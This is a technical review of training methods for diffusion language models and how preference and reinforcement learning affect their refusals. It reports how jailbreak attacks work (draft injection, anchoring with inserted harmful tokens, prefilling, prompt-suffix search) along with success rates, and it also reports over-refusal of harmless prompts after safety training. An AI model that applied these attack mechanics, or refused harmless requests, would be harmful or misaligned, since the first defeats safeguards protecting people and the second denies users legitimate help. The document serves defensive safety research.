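The other estimator in *d2*, d2-AnyOrder, extends the one-pass scoring of autoregressive models to whatever order the decoder used. It places one mask per token beside the finished response and restricts attention so that each mask can attend only to tokens decoded before its own. A single pass over this double-length input gives every token's probability.

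The result is exact only if the model also generates text under these restrictions, which ordinary masked diffusion models don't. On LLaDA's own answers to GSM8K questions, the true average log-probability was −0.128 per token, while d2-AnyOrder estimated −3.051. A developer must therefore start with a model trained for this kind of attention, or retrain an existing one. On a converted 1.7B version of Qwen3, d2-AnyOrder raised GSM8K accuracy from 62% to 67%, while diffu-GRPO reached 63% with the same compute.

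In one safety-related experiment, Wang, Turok and colleagues trained a 190-million-parameter model to write toxic text as a test for red-teaming, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. The score started at −9.2 and had a maximum of 0. With equal compute, d2-AnyOrder reached −0.7, d2-StepMerge reached −1.5, and DDPO, a step-level method from image generation, reached −8.6. The experiment shows that training on step probabilities can change the tone of a small model's text, but it used no prompts, so it didn't test refusal.

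### Related methods without recorded trajectories

Some diffusion models predict ratios instead of token probabilities. For each possible change to one token, the network estimates how much more or less likely the altered text is than the original, and this estimate is called the concrete score. Score entropy policy optimization (SEPO), from *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), builds a clipped policy-gradient objective on these scores, so it needs no likelihood for the whole text. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes SEPO's gradients as stable and low-variance.

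SEPO uses the scores for the finished text. Huang and colleagues object that such methods ignore the intermediate steps. LLaDA and Dream predict token probabilities rather than scores, so SEPO doesn't apply to them directly.

DPO has a different difficulty because its preference pairs usually come from people or other models, so there is no trajectory to record. Step-level versions have to create intermediate states by adding noise to the finished responses. *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) applies DPO to single steps of a process in which tokens change at random times. In its experiment on structured binary sequences, training shifted the model towards the preferred sequences without breaking their structure, but this task is very different from choosing between a refusal and a harmful answer. The later *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise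 Decomposition* works on a larger scale and covers DNA and protein design as well as language. At each step, it trains the model's prediction of the finished sequence.

### Comparisons with whole-response methods

The step-level methods have outperformed the alternatives in most direct comparisons, but the baselines were often weak. *d2* compares StepMerge mainly with diffu-GRPO, the crudest of the one-pass methods. With equal compute on LLaDA, StepMerge did better on Sudoku, Countdown and GSM8K, and somewhat better on MATH500. On Dream, it scored 91% on Sudoku and 80% on GSM8K, compared with 79% and 73% for diffu-GRPO.

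*d2* also claims the best results of any diffusion model on these benchmarks, but its table leaves out the stronger ELBO methods. *d2* scores 56.6 on Countdown, well below the 70.7 reported for SPG and the 81.0 for ESPO, which uses one ELBO ratio per response. The table does include LLaDA 1.5, but that model was not trained on these particular tasks.

Zhan compares AGRPO with SPG, but takes SPG's scores from the SPG paper. Zhan's tests used a different prompt, a more forgiving answer parser and a cleaned version of GSM8K, and the untrained LLaDA scored higher than in the SPG paper on three of the four tests. The table therefore shows each method's gain over its own study's baseline, for 256-token responses.

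| | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGRPO | 88.0 | 39.4 | 79.7 | 95.2 |
| Gain over Zhan's LLaDA baseline | 8.1 | 2.8 | 59.4 | 69.7 |
| SPG | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| Gain over SPG's LLaDA baseline | 8.9 | 7.6 | 53.9 | 66.3 |

By this measure, AGRPO leads on the puzzles and SPG on mathematics, although AGRPO gained more on GSM8K with 512-token responses (9.9 points against 4.7). SPG with DiPOD's regularizer has since scored 80.1 on Countdown and 97.6 on Sudoku, slightly above AGRPO. AGRPO takes more computation per update. In a controlled run that scored only eight denoising steps, each AGRPO training step took 53.3 seconds, compared with 44.6 for SPG and 43.8 for diffu-GRPO. *d-TreeRPO* (2025) criticizes ELBO methods for needing many passes to be accurate, but ESPO, an ELBO method, uses only two draws.

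Wang, Yang and colleagues ran the fairest tests, comparing TraceRL with training that used random masks and training that used complementary masks, as in coupled-GRPO. On a block diffusion model, they restricted the other two methods' masks to the blocks the decoder used. On Dream, they gave the other two methods extra masked copies of each response to make up for TraceRL's additional passes. The model learned best with TraceRL in both cases, although the evidence consists of training curves.

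Their fine-tuning experiment helps explain why. They trained Dream on 2,000 worked solutions, changing only which partly filled versions of each solution they used. The "own order" row uses the order in which Dream would have filled in the text.

| Partly filled versions | Tokens processed (millions) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | 1.1 | 39.6 |
| Random masks, 35 copies | 39.2 | 45.1 |
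| Random masks within left-to-right blocks | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| The same, two copies | 78.4 | 53.4 |
| Dream's own order | 39.2 | 54.4 |

With equal compute, following the model's own order beat random masking by 9.3 points, but left-to-right blocks alone accounted for 7.5 of those points. An ELBO method can also use such blocks, as SPG does. Much of the advantage of recorded trajectories may therefore come from putting the model in roughly the right states rather than from having the exact probability of each step.

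### Training for one decoder

A trajectory probability is specific to one decoding rule, so changing the rule after training could in principle undo the benefit. The results for mathematics and puzzles are reassuring. AGRPO trains with random unmasking, but Zhan's main tests use confidence-based unmasking. On GSM8K, AGRPO's gain over LLaDA was 17.2 points with random unmasking and 8.1 with confidence-based unmasking. On Countdown, it scored about 80% with both. When decoding was cut to 32 steps for 384 tokens, AGRPO still answered 59.7% of GSM8K questions correctly, about eight times LLaDA's score.

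Block size can matter more. The 4B SDAR model was built for blocks of four tokens, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 67.4% to 60.2% when Wang, Yang and colleagues ran it with blocks of eight. Further training with TraceRL at that block size raised it to 67.7%.

Safety training faces a harder version of this problem, because an attack like DIJA puts the model in states that the usual decoder would never reach. A model that refuses from the start generates trajectories made up of refusals. Training on these, even with exact probabilities, doesn't directly teach the model to recover from the attacker's text unless training also starts from harmful intermediate states.

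## What preference pairs do to refusal and harmlessness

LLaDA 1.5 improved on all nine of its benchmarks, but none measured safety. Zhu and colleagues label four of them alignment benchmarks, but these test instruction following and the quality of open-ended answers. Safety also made up only a small share of the training data. In the preprint's statement on wider impact, the researchers warn that the model may invent facts but don't mention harmful requests.

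### LLaDA 1.5 in other researchers' safety tests

Two groups have tested LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 side by side. Jeung and colleagues compared them in their work on A2D, their safety method. Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) compared them in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, a study of attacks on the denoising process. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | LLaDA, Jeung and colleagues | LLaDA 1.5, same tests | LLaDA, Yamabe and Sakuma | LLaDA 1.5, same tests |
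|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or zero-shot | 14.6 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| PAIR | 77.5 | 70.6 | 44.3 | 45.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| DIJA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 92.0 | 89.7 |
| Prefilling | 69.6 | 67.7 | – | – |
| PAD | – | – | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| First-Step GCG | – | – | 58.0 | 49.5 |
| Crescendo | – | – | 81.3 | 81.7 |

LLaDA 1.5 is at best slightly safer than LLaDA. Its average rate in the first set of tests is 58.4%, against 60.2% for LLaDA. In the second set, which also includes an "anchoring" attack at five strengths, its rate averages 2.8 points lower across all attacks. Many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

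The preference training also left LLaDA's refusals as shallow as before. Jeung and colleagues had the base LLaDA, which has no instruction tuning, write harmful answers to 150 prompts. They then revealed those answers one token at a time and measured how much each tuned model's predictions differed from the base model's. LLaDA Instruct and LLaDA 1.5 both differed strongly in the first few steps and much less after that. The pattern was the same whether tokens were revealed left to right, by confidence or in random order.

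### Why the two sets of rates differ

The 60.2% average and the 2.0% rate measure different things, because the average covers five kinds of test, most of them strong attacks. The closest comparison is between 14.6% and 2.0%, but those tests also used different requests. Jeung and colleagues describe their zero-shot test as a set of fixed prompts meant to draw harmful responses, which may be harder to refuse than bare requests. They used the first 160 prompts of HarmBench, while Yamabe and Sakuma used the 100 in JailbreakBench's JBB-Behaviors.

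Response length also affects how often attacks succeed. Jeung and colleagues let the models write 512 tokens because this tended to produce high success rates. When they shortened the responses of the original LLaDA 1.5, PAIR succeeded less often. Yamabe and Sakuma used 128 tokens.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. For the PAIR attack on LLaDA, Yamabe and Sakuma report a success rate of 44.3% with GPT-4o as the judge, 41.7% with a check for refusal phrases, and 5.0% with LLaMA Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text. They found that the attack sometimes weakened the original request so much that the answer was neither a refusal nor harmful.

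Neither set of tests is consistently harder. LLaDA did much better against PAIR in the second set and much worse against ReNeLLM. Jeung and colleagues ran DIJA on prompts from JailbreakBench and got 87.5% for LLaDA and 90.0% for LLaDA 1.5, close to the 92.0% and 89.7% in the other study. The choice of prompts therefore probably explains part of the difference.

### VRPO on safe and harmful pairs

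The most direct evidence on safety comes from a baseline that Jeung and colleagues trained to compare with A2D. They applied VRPO to LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, using pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each pair had a preferred safe response and a rejected harmful response to the same prompt.

Another baseline, refusal fine-tuning, used no preference pairs. It trained the models to fill in complete refusals, such as "I'm sorry…", to harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The size of the BeaverTails data is unclear, because the main text gives 30,000 examples and the appendix gives 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful.

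Both baselines used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They used the same learning rate, but VRPO processed four pairs at a time, while refusal fine-tuning processed 16 examples. For VRPO, Jeung and colleagues drew one mask at each of multiple masking levels and used the same masks for the trained and reference models. They don't report the number of levels, β, or the number of pairs.

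The reported compute suggests that VRPO used few draws. A training step on one example took 9.7 trillion operations for refusal fine-tuning and 29.0 trillion for VRPO. With LoRA, the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass, because the frozen weights need no gradients. Refusal fine-tuning therefore takes the equivalent of two forward passes. VRPO with one draw takes the equivalent of six, because each of the two responses needs a forward and a backward pass through the trained model and a forward pass through the reference model. This threefold difference matches the reported figures almost exactly. Eight draws would have taken about 233 trillion operations. Either the compute estimate leaves out the additional draws, or the training used fewer than the description implies.

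The table gives attack success rates in per cent on HarmBench.

| Model and training | Zero-shot | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefilling | DIJA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6 | 77.5 | 56.5 | 69.6 | 82.9 | 60.2 |
| with refusal fine-tuning | 5.0 | 65.4 | 41.7 | 65.8 | 79.6 | 51.5 |
| with VRPO | 2.5 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 9.0 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 12.7 | 70.6 | 58.3 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 58.4 |
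| with refusal fine-tuning | 7.1 | 49.6 | 44.8 | 66.0 | 80.6 | 49.6 |
| with VRPO | 11.0 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 57.3 | 72.5 | 48.6 |
| Dream | 0.2 | 11.0 | 41.5 | 64.0 | 84.4 | 40.2 |
| with refusal fine-tuning | 0.0 | 31.9 | 30.2 | 34.4 | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| with VRPO | 0.0 | 4.0 | 28.5 | 12.7 | 68.1 | 22.7 |

VRPO reduced the HarmBench average by 38.6 points on LLaDA and 17.5 on Dream, far more than refusal fine-tuning did. On LLaDA 1.5, the two methods were about equal. VRPO also did better than refusal fine-tuning for LLaDA and Dream on two other benchmarks. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, LLaDA's average was 7.3% after VRPO and 45.5% after refusal fine-tuning. On JailbreakBench, the averages were 13.8% and 42.3%. The margins for Dream were smaller, at 11 to 13 points.

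The methods differed most in the prefilling attack on LLaDA, where the success rate was 65.8% after refusal fine-tuning and 9.0% after VRPO. The rejected responses probably explain the gap. VRPO partly masks these harmful answers and trains the model to make the missing tokens less likely. Refusal fine-tuning masks only refusals, so the model is never trained on a partly written harmful answer.

On HarmBench, DIJA still succeeded at least 45% of the time on every model after VRPO. Its success rate on LLaDA was lower on AdvBench (11.3%) and JailbreakBench (22.5%). A fill-in-the-sentence attack on Dream succeeded more than 60% of the time.

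Training on safe examples alone helped little. Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on the safe part of BeaverTails, without refusals to harmful prompts, and each model's average was then between 59% and 60%. LLaDA's zero-shot rate rose from 14.6% to 44.0%.

### The effect on capability and harmless requests

The next table shows the same models' scores on general capability tests. "General" is an average over six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, "mathematics" combines GSM8K and GPQA, and "code" combines HumanEval and MBPP. The last column shows how often the models answered harmless prompts that look harmful. Jeung and colleagues used the 70 longest such prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. All figures are percentages.

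| Model and training | General | Mathematics | Code | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 66.6 | 41.4 | 32.6 | 55.7 |
| with refusal fine-tuning | 66.2 | 37.0 | 29.8 | 25.7 |
| with VRPO | 66.5 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 44.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 32.0 | 45.7 |
| with refusal fine-tuning | 66.7 | 40.4 | 29.3 | 28.6 |
| with VRPO | 67.0 | 46.0 | 32.1 | 20.0 |
| Dream | 63.0 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 14.3 |
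| with refusal fine-tuning | 62.0 | 46.9 | 54.3 | 4.3 |
| with VRPO | 62.9 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 12.9 |

VRPO lowered scores by at most about one point in any capability category, whereas refusal fine-tuning lowered the mathematics scores by 4 to 10 points. The LLaDA models could write only 64 tokens per answer on GSM8K, so their mathematics scores are much lower here than in most other studies.

VRPO increased over-refusal. LLaDA answered 31 of the 70 prompts instead of 39, and Dream answered nine instead of ten, differences that could be due to chance. LLaDA 1.5 went from 32 to 14, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. Both training methods also raised refusal rates on XSTest.

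### No comparison with naive DPO

The results for LLaDA and Dream suggest that preference pairs can improve safety substantially, but they don't show that variance reduction helped. Jeung and colleagues did not compare VRPO with naive DPO, which uses one draw and independent masks and might have done as well. In the experiments on general preference data, sharing masks reduced the variance of the preference score almost a thousandfold but had mixed effects on the benchmarks.

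The comparison with refusal fine-tuning also doesn't isolate the effect of using pairs. VRPO used different training data, a smaller batch size, and about three times the computation per example, and it trained on harmful answers as well as safe ones. A clean test would train one model on the same safety pairs several times, changing only the number of draws and whether the policy and reference models share masks. Another run on the preferred responses alone would show what the rejected ones add.

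### A second test of DPO

Yamabe and Sakuma also used DPO as a baseline, with one version for each model. Their results therefore can't isolate the estimator's effect either, but they do show how DPO affects other attacks. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 → 4.3 | 1.0 → 4.0 | 79.7 → 39.0 |
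| PAIR | 44.3 → 31.3 | 45.3 → 36.0 | 98.0 → 67.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7 → 88.3 | 96.7 → 90.7 | 79.3 → 82.3 |
| Crescendo | 81.3 → 74.0 | 81.7 → 74.3 | 93.0 → 85.7 |
| PAD | 67.3 → 35.3 | 61.7 → 36.0 | 99.3 → 98.0 |
| DIJA | 92.0 → 88.0 | 89.7 → 87.0 | 97.3 → 98.3 |
| First-Step GCG | 58.0 → 46.3 | 49.5 → 42.0 | 92.7 → 57.7 |

DPO lowered most of the rates, though usually by less than VRPO did on LLaDA in the other study. The two studies differ in too many ways for this to count as evidence for VRPO's estimator.

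Plain requests are the exception, because LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 seem to have become slightly less safe on them, although MMaDA, which had answered most of them, became much safer. The rise in unsafe answers was small when measured with GPT-4o, and for LLaDA it could be chance. It was much larger when measured with LLaMA Guard 3, from 1.0% to 18.0% for LLaDA and from 0.7% to 14.7% for LLaDA 1.5. The share of LLaDA's answers without a stock refusal phrase also rose, from 5.3% to 12.0%.

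This looks like the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in autoregressive models, where DPO made refusals less likely. But many of the answers that LLaMA Guard 3 flagged may have been harmless. On 50 AdvBench requests, it flagged 24% of LLaDA's answers after DPO, while GPT-4o judged 4% harmful and only 10% lacked a refusal phrase. At least 14% of the answers were therefore flagged despite containing a refusal phrase. Someone would have to read those answers to find out whether they refuse and then comply.

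### The weak result on LLaDA 1.5

VRPO lowered the average attack success rate by 9.8 points on LLaDA 1.5, about a quarter of the drop on LLaDA. LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA already trained with one round of VRPO, so earlier preference training may make further preference training less effective. The DPO loss does not require this, since every pair starts with a score of zero for both models.

Other training affected the two models about equally. Refusal fine-tuning lowered LLaDA's average by 8.7 points and LLaDA 1.5's by 8.8. In the tests by Yamabe and Sakuma, DPO lowered success across all attacks, including the five anchoring strengths, by an average of 11.2 points on LLaDA and 9.0 on LLaDA 1.5. The problem may therefore lie in this VRPO run rather than in LLaDA 1.5.

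An unlucky training run is one possible explanation. Jeung and colleagues average their results over three random seeds and report small standard deviations, but they don't say whether each seed is a separate training run. The original models have similar standard deviations, which can only come from repeated testing.

Too little training is a less likely explanation, because the run clearly changed the model. LLaDA 1.5 answered fewer than half as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as before, but the success rate of zero-shot harmful prompts fell only from 12.7% to 11.0%. The model became more reluctant to answer long prompts that look harmful, but not much better at recognizing prompts that are harmful.

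### Short refusals and long harmful answers

ELBO-based DPO may struggle particularly with safety pairs in which the preferred response is a short refusal and the rejected one is a long harmful answer. This is an inference from how the estimator works, and neither study tested it.

Let D̂ be the estimated ELBO of a response under the trained model minus its estimated ELBO under the reference model. VRPO draws separate masks for the two responses, so Zhu and colleagues' formula for the variance of the preference score splits into two parts:

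$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s}) = \beta^2\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat{D}(y_w)\big) + \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat{D}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

With shared masks and the fixed-count estimator, a single draw of D̂ is the response length times the average change in log-probability over the masked tokens. Suppose this average has a standard deviation of 0.05 across draws for both a 10-token refusal and a 300-token harmful answer.

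| | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of D̂, one draw | 0.5 | 15 |
| Standard deviation of D̂, eight draws | 0.18 | 5.3 |
| Share of the score's variance | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With β at 0.2 and eight draws, the score has a variance of about 1.1, nearly all of it from the harmful answer. This total is close to the 1.0 that Zhu and colleagues measured on general preference data.

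That noise also affects how strongly the model learns the refusal, because DPO multiplies the gradients of both responses by the same weight. If the correct score is 1.5, the weight should be 0.18. An error of one standard deviation in the harmful answer's estimate changes the weight to 0.07 or 0.39, while the same error for the refusal hardly changes it. The masks drawn for the harmful answer largely determine how much the refusal counts in that update. The effect is milder over many updates, since the average weight would be about 0.22 instead of 0.18.

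The harmful answer also dominates the correct score. Lowering the log-probability of each of its 300 tokens by 0.02 adds as much to the score as raising that of each of the refusal's 10 tokens by 0.6. A refusal's log-likelihood also can't rise above zero, so a refusal that starts at −8 can add at most 1.6 to the score, while lowering the harmful answer's likelihood can add to it without limit. DPO can therefore steadily raise the score on such a pair while barely making the refusal more likely. Exact likelihoods wouldn't prevent this, so it applies to autoregressive models too.

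Shallow refusals could make the noise worse. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of each token of the harmful answer by 0.2 when more than 90% of the answer is masked, and has no effect at lower masking levels. The ELBO falls by 6, but a single-draw estimate falls by 60 one time in ten and otherwise stays the same. The standard deviation of the estimated change is 18, three times the true change. Even with eight random draws, there is a 43% chance that none detects any change. Spacing the eight masking levels evenly would reduce that chance to about 20%.

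This example assumes that preference training changes a model mainly in the early steps of denoising. Measurements by Jeung and colleagues suggest this, but they compared tuned models with the base model rather than with the reference model from a DPO run.

The length problem may also be smaller in their VRPO experiment. The preferred responses are safe but need not be refusals, and a safe answer that offers an alternative can be as long as a harmful one. They don't report the response lengths.

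If the imbalance is real, a developer could give the longer response more draws. In the example, changing from eight draws each to one for the refusal and 15 for the harmful answer would cut the variance of the score by 46%. It would also make the refusal's gradient noisier, so a less extreme split would probably be better.

Dividing each ELBO difference by response length, as ESPO does in reinforcement learning, would equalize the noise but shift the balance toward the refusal. If the refusal's ELBO has risen by 2 and the harmful answer's has fallen by 5.5, the refusal contributes 27% of the score without the division and 92% with it. A developer could compute the two variances separately on a few hundred safety pairs, using a model partway through training, before choosing between these remedies.

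## Reinforcement learning for refusal, and training from partly harmful drafts

DIJA, the attack that supplies part of the response, often still worked after VRPO training. Recovery Alignment, a reinforcement learning method by Yamabe and Sakuma, addresses such attacks by starting training from partly harmful drafts. An earlier method, MOSA, trains the model to refuse in the middle of the response. A2D trains the model on individual tokens and doesn't need a likelihood for the whole response.

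### How refusal fades as the draft fills in

Jeung and colleagues found LLaDA's refusals shallow by comparing tuned models with the base model while revealing harmful answers token by token. At each step, they measured the divergence between the two predictions for the next position, i_k:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_S)_{i_k} \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_S)_{i_k}\Big)$$

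S is the set of positions already revealed, and a divergence of zero means the two predictions are identical. The divergence fell quickly after the first few steps, so the tuned models continued a harmful answer much as the base model would once more of it was visible.

The divergence between the models probably declines somewhat on any text, because visible words narrow down the next one and the models' predictions then differ less. The measurement covers only harmful answers, so it doesn't show how much of the decline is specific to safety. But the decline isn't inevitable, because the divergence stayed high in later steps after A2D training.

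Yamabe and Sakuma measured the consequences with their anchoring attack. At a chosen step, the tester replaces the model's predictions with a harmful answer, remasks most of it as usual, and lets the model finish. With 128 tokens and 128 steps, intervening at step 4 leaves about four tokens of the harmful answer in the draft. One such token raised the attack's success rate against LLaDA from 2.0% to 17.3%, four raised it to 44.0%, and 16 to 88.7%. With four tokens, the probability of a stock refusal phrase was already close to zero.

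Inserted words don't have to be harmful to make refusal less likely. On one test prompt, Yamabe and Sakuma put single words in the middle of an otherwise empty response. Words suggesting that an answer was under way substantially lowered the probability of refusal, and so did some unrelated words. Words about the harmful subject had no consistent effect, probably because refusals often mention the subject too.

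*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced refusals during generation and found that refusal signals are concentrated in the early denoising steps and at the start of the response. It also found that the tokens the model keeps early strongly affect whether the final response is safe.

### An attacker's likelihood estimate

An attacker who can't edit the draft can search for a prompt suffix that makes a harmful answer more likely. The search follows the gradient of the answer's log-likelihood, so it has the same estimation problem as preference training. Yamabe and Sakuma compared a Monte Carlo estimate using 64 samples with a one-pass estimate from a fully masked response. Against LLaDA, attacks using the one-pass estimate succeeded 58.0% of the time and took 0.2 hours per prompt, compared with 20.0% and 4.3 hours for the Monte Carlo estimate. They attribute the difference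 to noise in the Monte Carlo estimates and the strong influence of the first step.

They also offer a proof that the one-pass estimate, divided by the number of steps, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The division appears to be a mistake. In the earlier two-token example, the undivided estimate of −1.609 is a valid lower bound on the true log-likelihood of −0.955, but dividing it gives −0.80, which is too high. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which suffix the attack selects, so it doesn't affect the experimental results.

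### What a fully masked start leaves out

Yamabe and Sakuma argue that standard safety training fails on such drafts because it only makes harmful answers unlikely from a fully masked start. Let z be a draft that contains part of a harmful answer y. The probability of writing y by way of z is

$$\pi(z \mid x)\;\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Training can make this product small by lowering only the first factor. Suppose a model writes a harmful opening half the time and completes the answer in 90% of those cases, so it gives harmful answers 45% of the time. If training lowers the chance of a harmful opening to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 0.09%. An attacker who supplies the opening still gets the full answer 90% of the time.

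Reinforcement learning is especially exposed to this problem, since a model that refuses from the start rarely reaches a harmful draft. Training from masks could still work, however, because all predictions share the same weights. Learning to refuse from an empty draft may therefore also change what the model does with a harmful one, though the size of this effect has to be measured.

### MOSA: a refusal in the middle of the response

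In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) introduced middle-token safety alignment (MOSA). They inserted phrases into LLaDA's responses at the first, 40th, 80th, 120th and 160th tokens and found that later insertions produced more harmful answers. They used affirmative phrases at the start and procedural ones further in, so the wording could partly explain the difference between the start and the middle.

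Xie and colleagues then tried to force such phrases by optimizing the prompt. This succeeded 33% of the time for the first token and 2% for the 30th. LLaDA tends to fill in its response from left to right, which makes the middle hard to control through the prompt. They concluded that a developer should put the refusal in the middle. The advantage disappears if the attacker can edit the draft directly, as in DIJA.

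For each harmful question, MOSA picks a refusal phrase s⁺ and a harmful phrase s⁻ from two prepared lists. It slides each phrase along tokens 20 to 60 of the response and keeps the placement with the highest log-probability. The reward is the difference between the two best scores:

$$R = \max_k \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(s^+_j \text{ at } k+j-1) \;-\; \max_k \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(s^-_j \text{ at } k+j-1)$$

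A phrase of eight tokens has 34 possible placements. The objective also subtracts 0.05 times the KL divergence from the original model. Each refusal phrase includes an end token, which is meant to end the response early even if an attacker controls its opening.

Xie and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but their algorithm samples no responses and uses no advantages or importance ratios. The reward is a difference between log-likelihoods, so they can differentiate it directly, much as in DPO. The conference paper doesn't specify the starting state, but Yamabe and Sakuma describe it as fully masked. If so, MOSA makes the same independence assumption as diffu-GRPO, but applies it to a short phrase instead of a whole response.

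The assumption gives higher scores to refusals that always start at the same position. If a model always wrote the same eight-token refusal but started it at token 25 half the time and at token 45 otherwise, each refusal token would have a probability of 0.5 at each of its two positions. The best score would be 8 × log 0.5, or −5.5, even though the model always refused.

The reward levelled off at about 15 to 18. Since the refusal's score can't exceed zero, the harmful phrase must have had a probability below one in three million at its most likely placement. This limit applies only to the prepared phrase under the one-pass estimate, so other harmful wordings could remain likely.

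Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct on 3,000 questions from SORRY-Bench, which took 12 minutes on two A100 processors. They trained a control model the same way, except that the reward applied to the opening tokens. They tested against eight attacks that change only the prompt. The figures are average attack success rates in per cent, measured with their own GPT-4.1 judge.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench |
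|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 73 | 74 |
| Refusal trained at the opening | 30 | 30 |
| MOSA | 7 | 8 |

The control isolates the effect of the refusal's position, which is large. MOSA also resisted three of the attacks when they targeted the middle tokens instead of the opening. It was weakest against attacks that hide the request in a metaphor or spread it over several simpler questions, which succeeded up to about 15% of the time. Capability scores fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.3 on GSM8K, from 66.4 to 65.9 on MMLU and from 32.8 to 30.4 on HumanEval. The tests did not measure over-refusal, although every training question was harmful.

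### Recovery Alignment: learning to leave a harmful draft

Recovery Alignment trains the model with GRPO, starting from drafts like those in the anchoring attack:

1. The training code takes a prompt and a response from BeaverTails and masks most of the response.
2. The model fills in the masks. It can't change the visible tokens, so it has to write a safe response around them. After "Sure", for example, it might continue with "I understand why you're asking, but I can't help with that."
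3. A reward model scores the finished response.
4. GRPO makes high-scoring completions more likely from the same draft.

The number of visible tokens grows steadily during training. Training failed when the drafts were heavily contaminated throughout, and choosing the number at random worked less well than increasing it steadily. If the drafts contained too many harmful tokens, the model learned to write meaningless text that the reward model scored highly.

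The exact probability of a completion would require every denoising step, as in the trajectory methods. Yamabe and Sakuma instead make one pass over the harmful draft z and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens that were masked in it, the set M:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) \approx \sum_{i \in M} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, z)$$

This is diffu-GRPO's estimate with part of a response left visible. It still treats the recovery tokens as independent, but the gradient now acts directly on predictions conditioned on harmful words.

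As printed, the importance ratio is the exponential of the difference between two such sums, with no division by length. With 112 masked tokens, an average rise of 0.01 per token would give a ratio of about 3, far above the clipping limit of 1.2. The ratio is exactly 1 if training makes only one update per batch, but the listed settings don't include the number of updates.

The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The "masked start" column gives results for the same reinforcement learning without harmful drafts. PAD inserts text suggesting that an answer has already begun, while PAIR, ReNeLLM and Crescendo rewrite the request or spread it over a conversation.

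| Attack | LLaDA | DPO | MOSA | Masked start | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Anchoring, 4 tokens | 44.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Anchoring, 16 tokens | 88.7 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| Anchoring, 32 tokens | 96.7 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 |
| PAD | 67.3 | 35.3 | 32.3 | 40.7 | 1.0 |
| DIJA | 92.0 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
| PAIR | 44.3 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
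| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| Crescendo | 81.3 | 74.0 | 66.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |

The last two columns are the best evidence for the argument about starting states, because they differ only in where training starts. Training from a masked start also helps with lightly contaminated drafts, halving the attack success rate when four tokens are inserted, but it helps much less with heavily contaminated ones. Recovery Alignment also did better against PAIR and Crescendo, which don't alter the draft. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest this is because the model gets more chances to notice harmful content as it appears during generation. ReNeLLM still usually succeeded, and so did anchoring when a quarter of the response was already fixed.

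MOSA does far worse here than in its own paper. Yamabe and Sakuma trained their version on PKU-SafeRLHF. Xie and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, which includes requests disguised with 20 jailbreaking methods, and they credit those requests for much of their control model's improvement. The attacks and judges also differed.

Recovery Alignment barely changed LLaDA's average score on 11 capability benchmarks, from 52.2 to 52.6, but some individual scores changed more. TruthfulQA rose from 47.6 to 53.4, while HumanEval fell from 22.0 to 17.1 and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 74.4 to 71.6. With a masked start, HumanEval fell only to 20.7 and PIQA to 73.7, so the harmful drafts may account for part of the loss. Training on harmful examples alone caused over-refusal, so Yamabe and Sakuma added harmless ones, but they don't report an over-refusal rate for the final model. Training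 took about 16 hours on four H100 processors.

The reward model was an existing one trained on general human preferences, not a dedicated safety reward model. A brief search found no other diffusion version of GRPO trained to refuse harmful requests.

### What ELBO-based DPO changes in a harmful draft

The argument about masked starts applies fully to one-pass methods such as diffu-GRPO, but only partly to ELBO-based DPO. DPO estimates the ELBO of a rejected answer from partly masked versions of that answer, so it trains the model on partly harmful drafts, including some that are nearly complete.

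In those drafts, the loss makes the original harmful words less likely but doesn't specify what should replace them. The preferred response appears only with its own words visible, so no training example combines a harmful draft with a safe continuation.

| Visible part of the response | Hidden part | Effect of ELBO-based DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refusal | More likely |
| Part of the refusal | Rest of the refusal | More likely |
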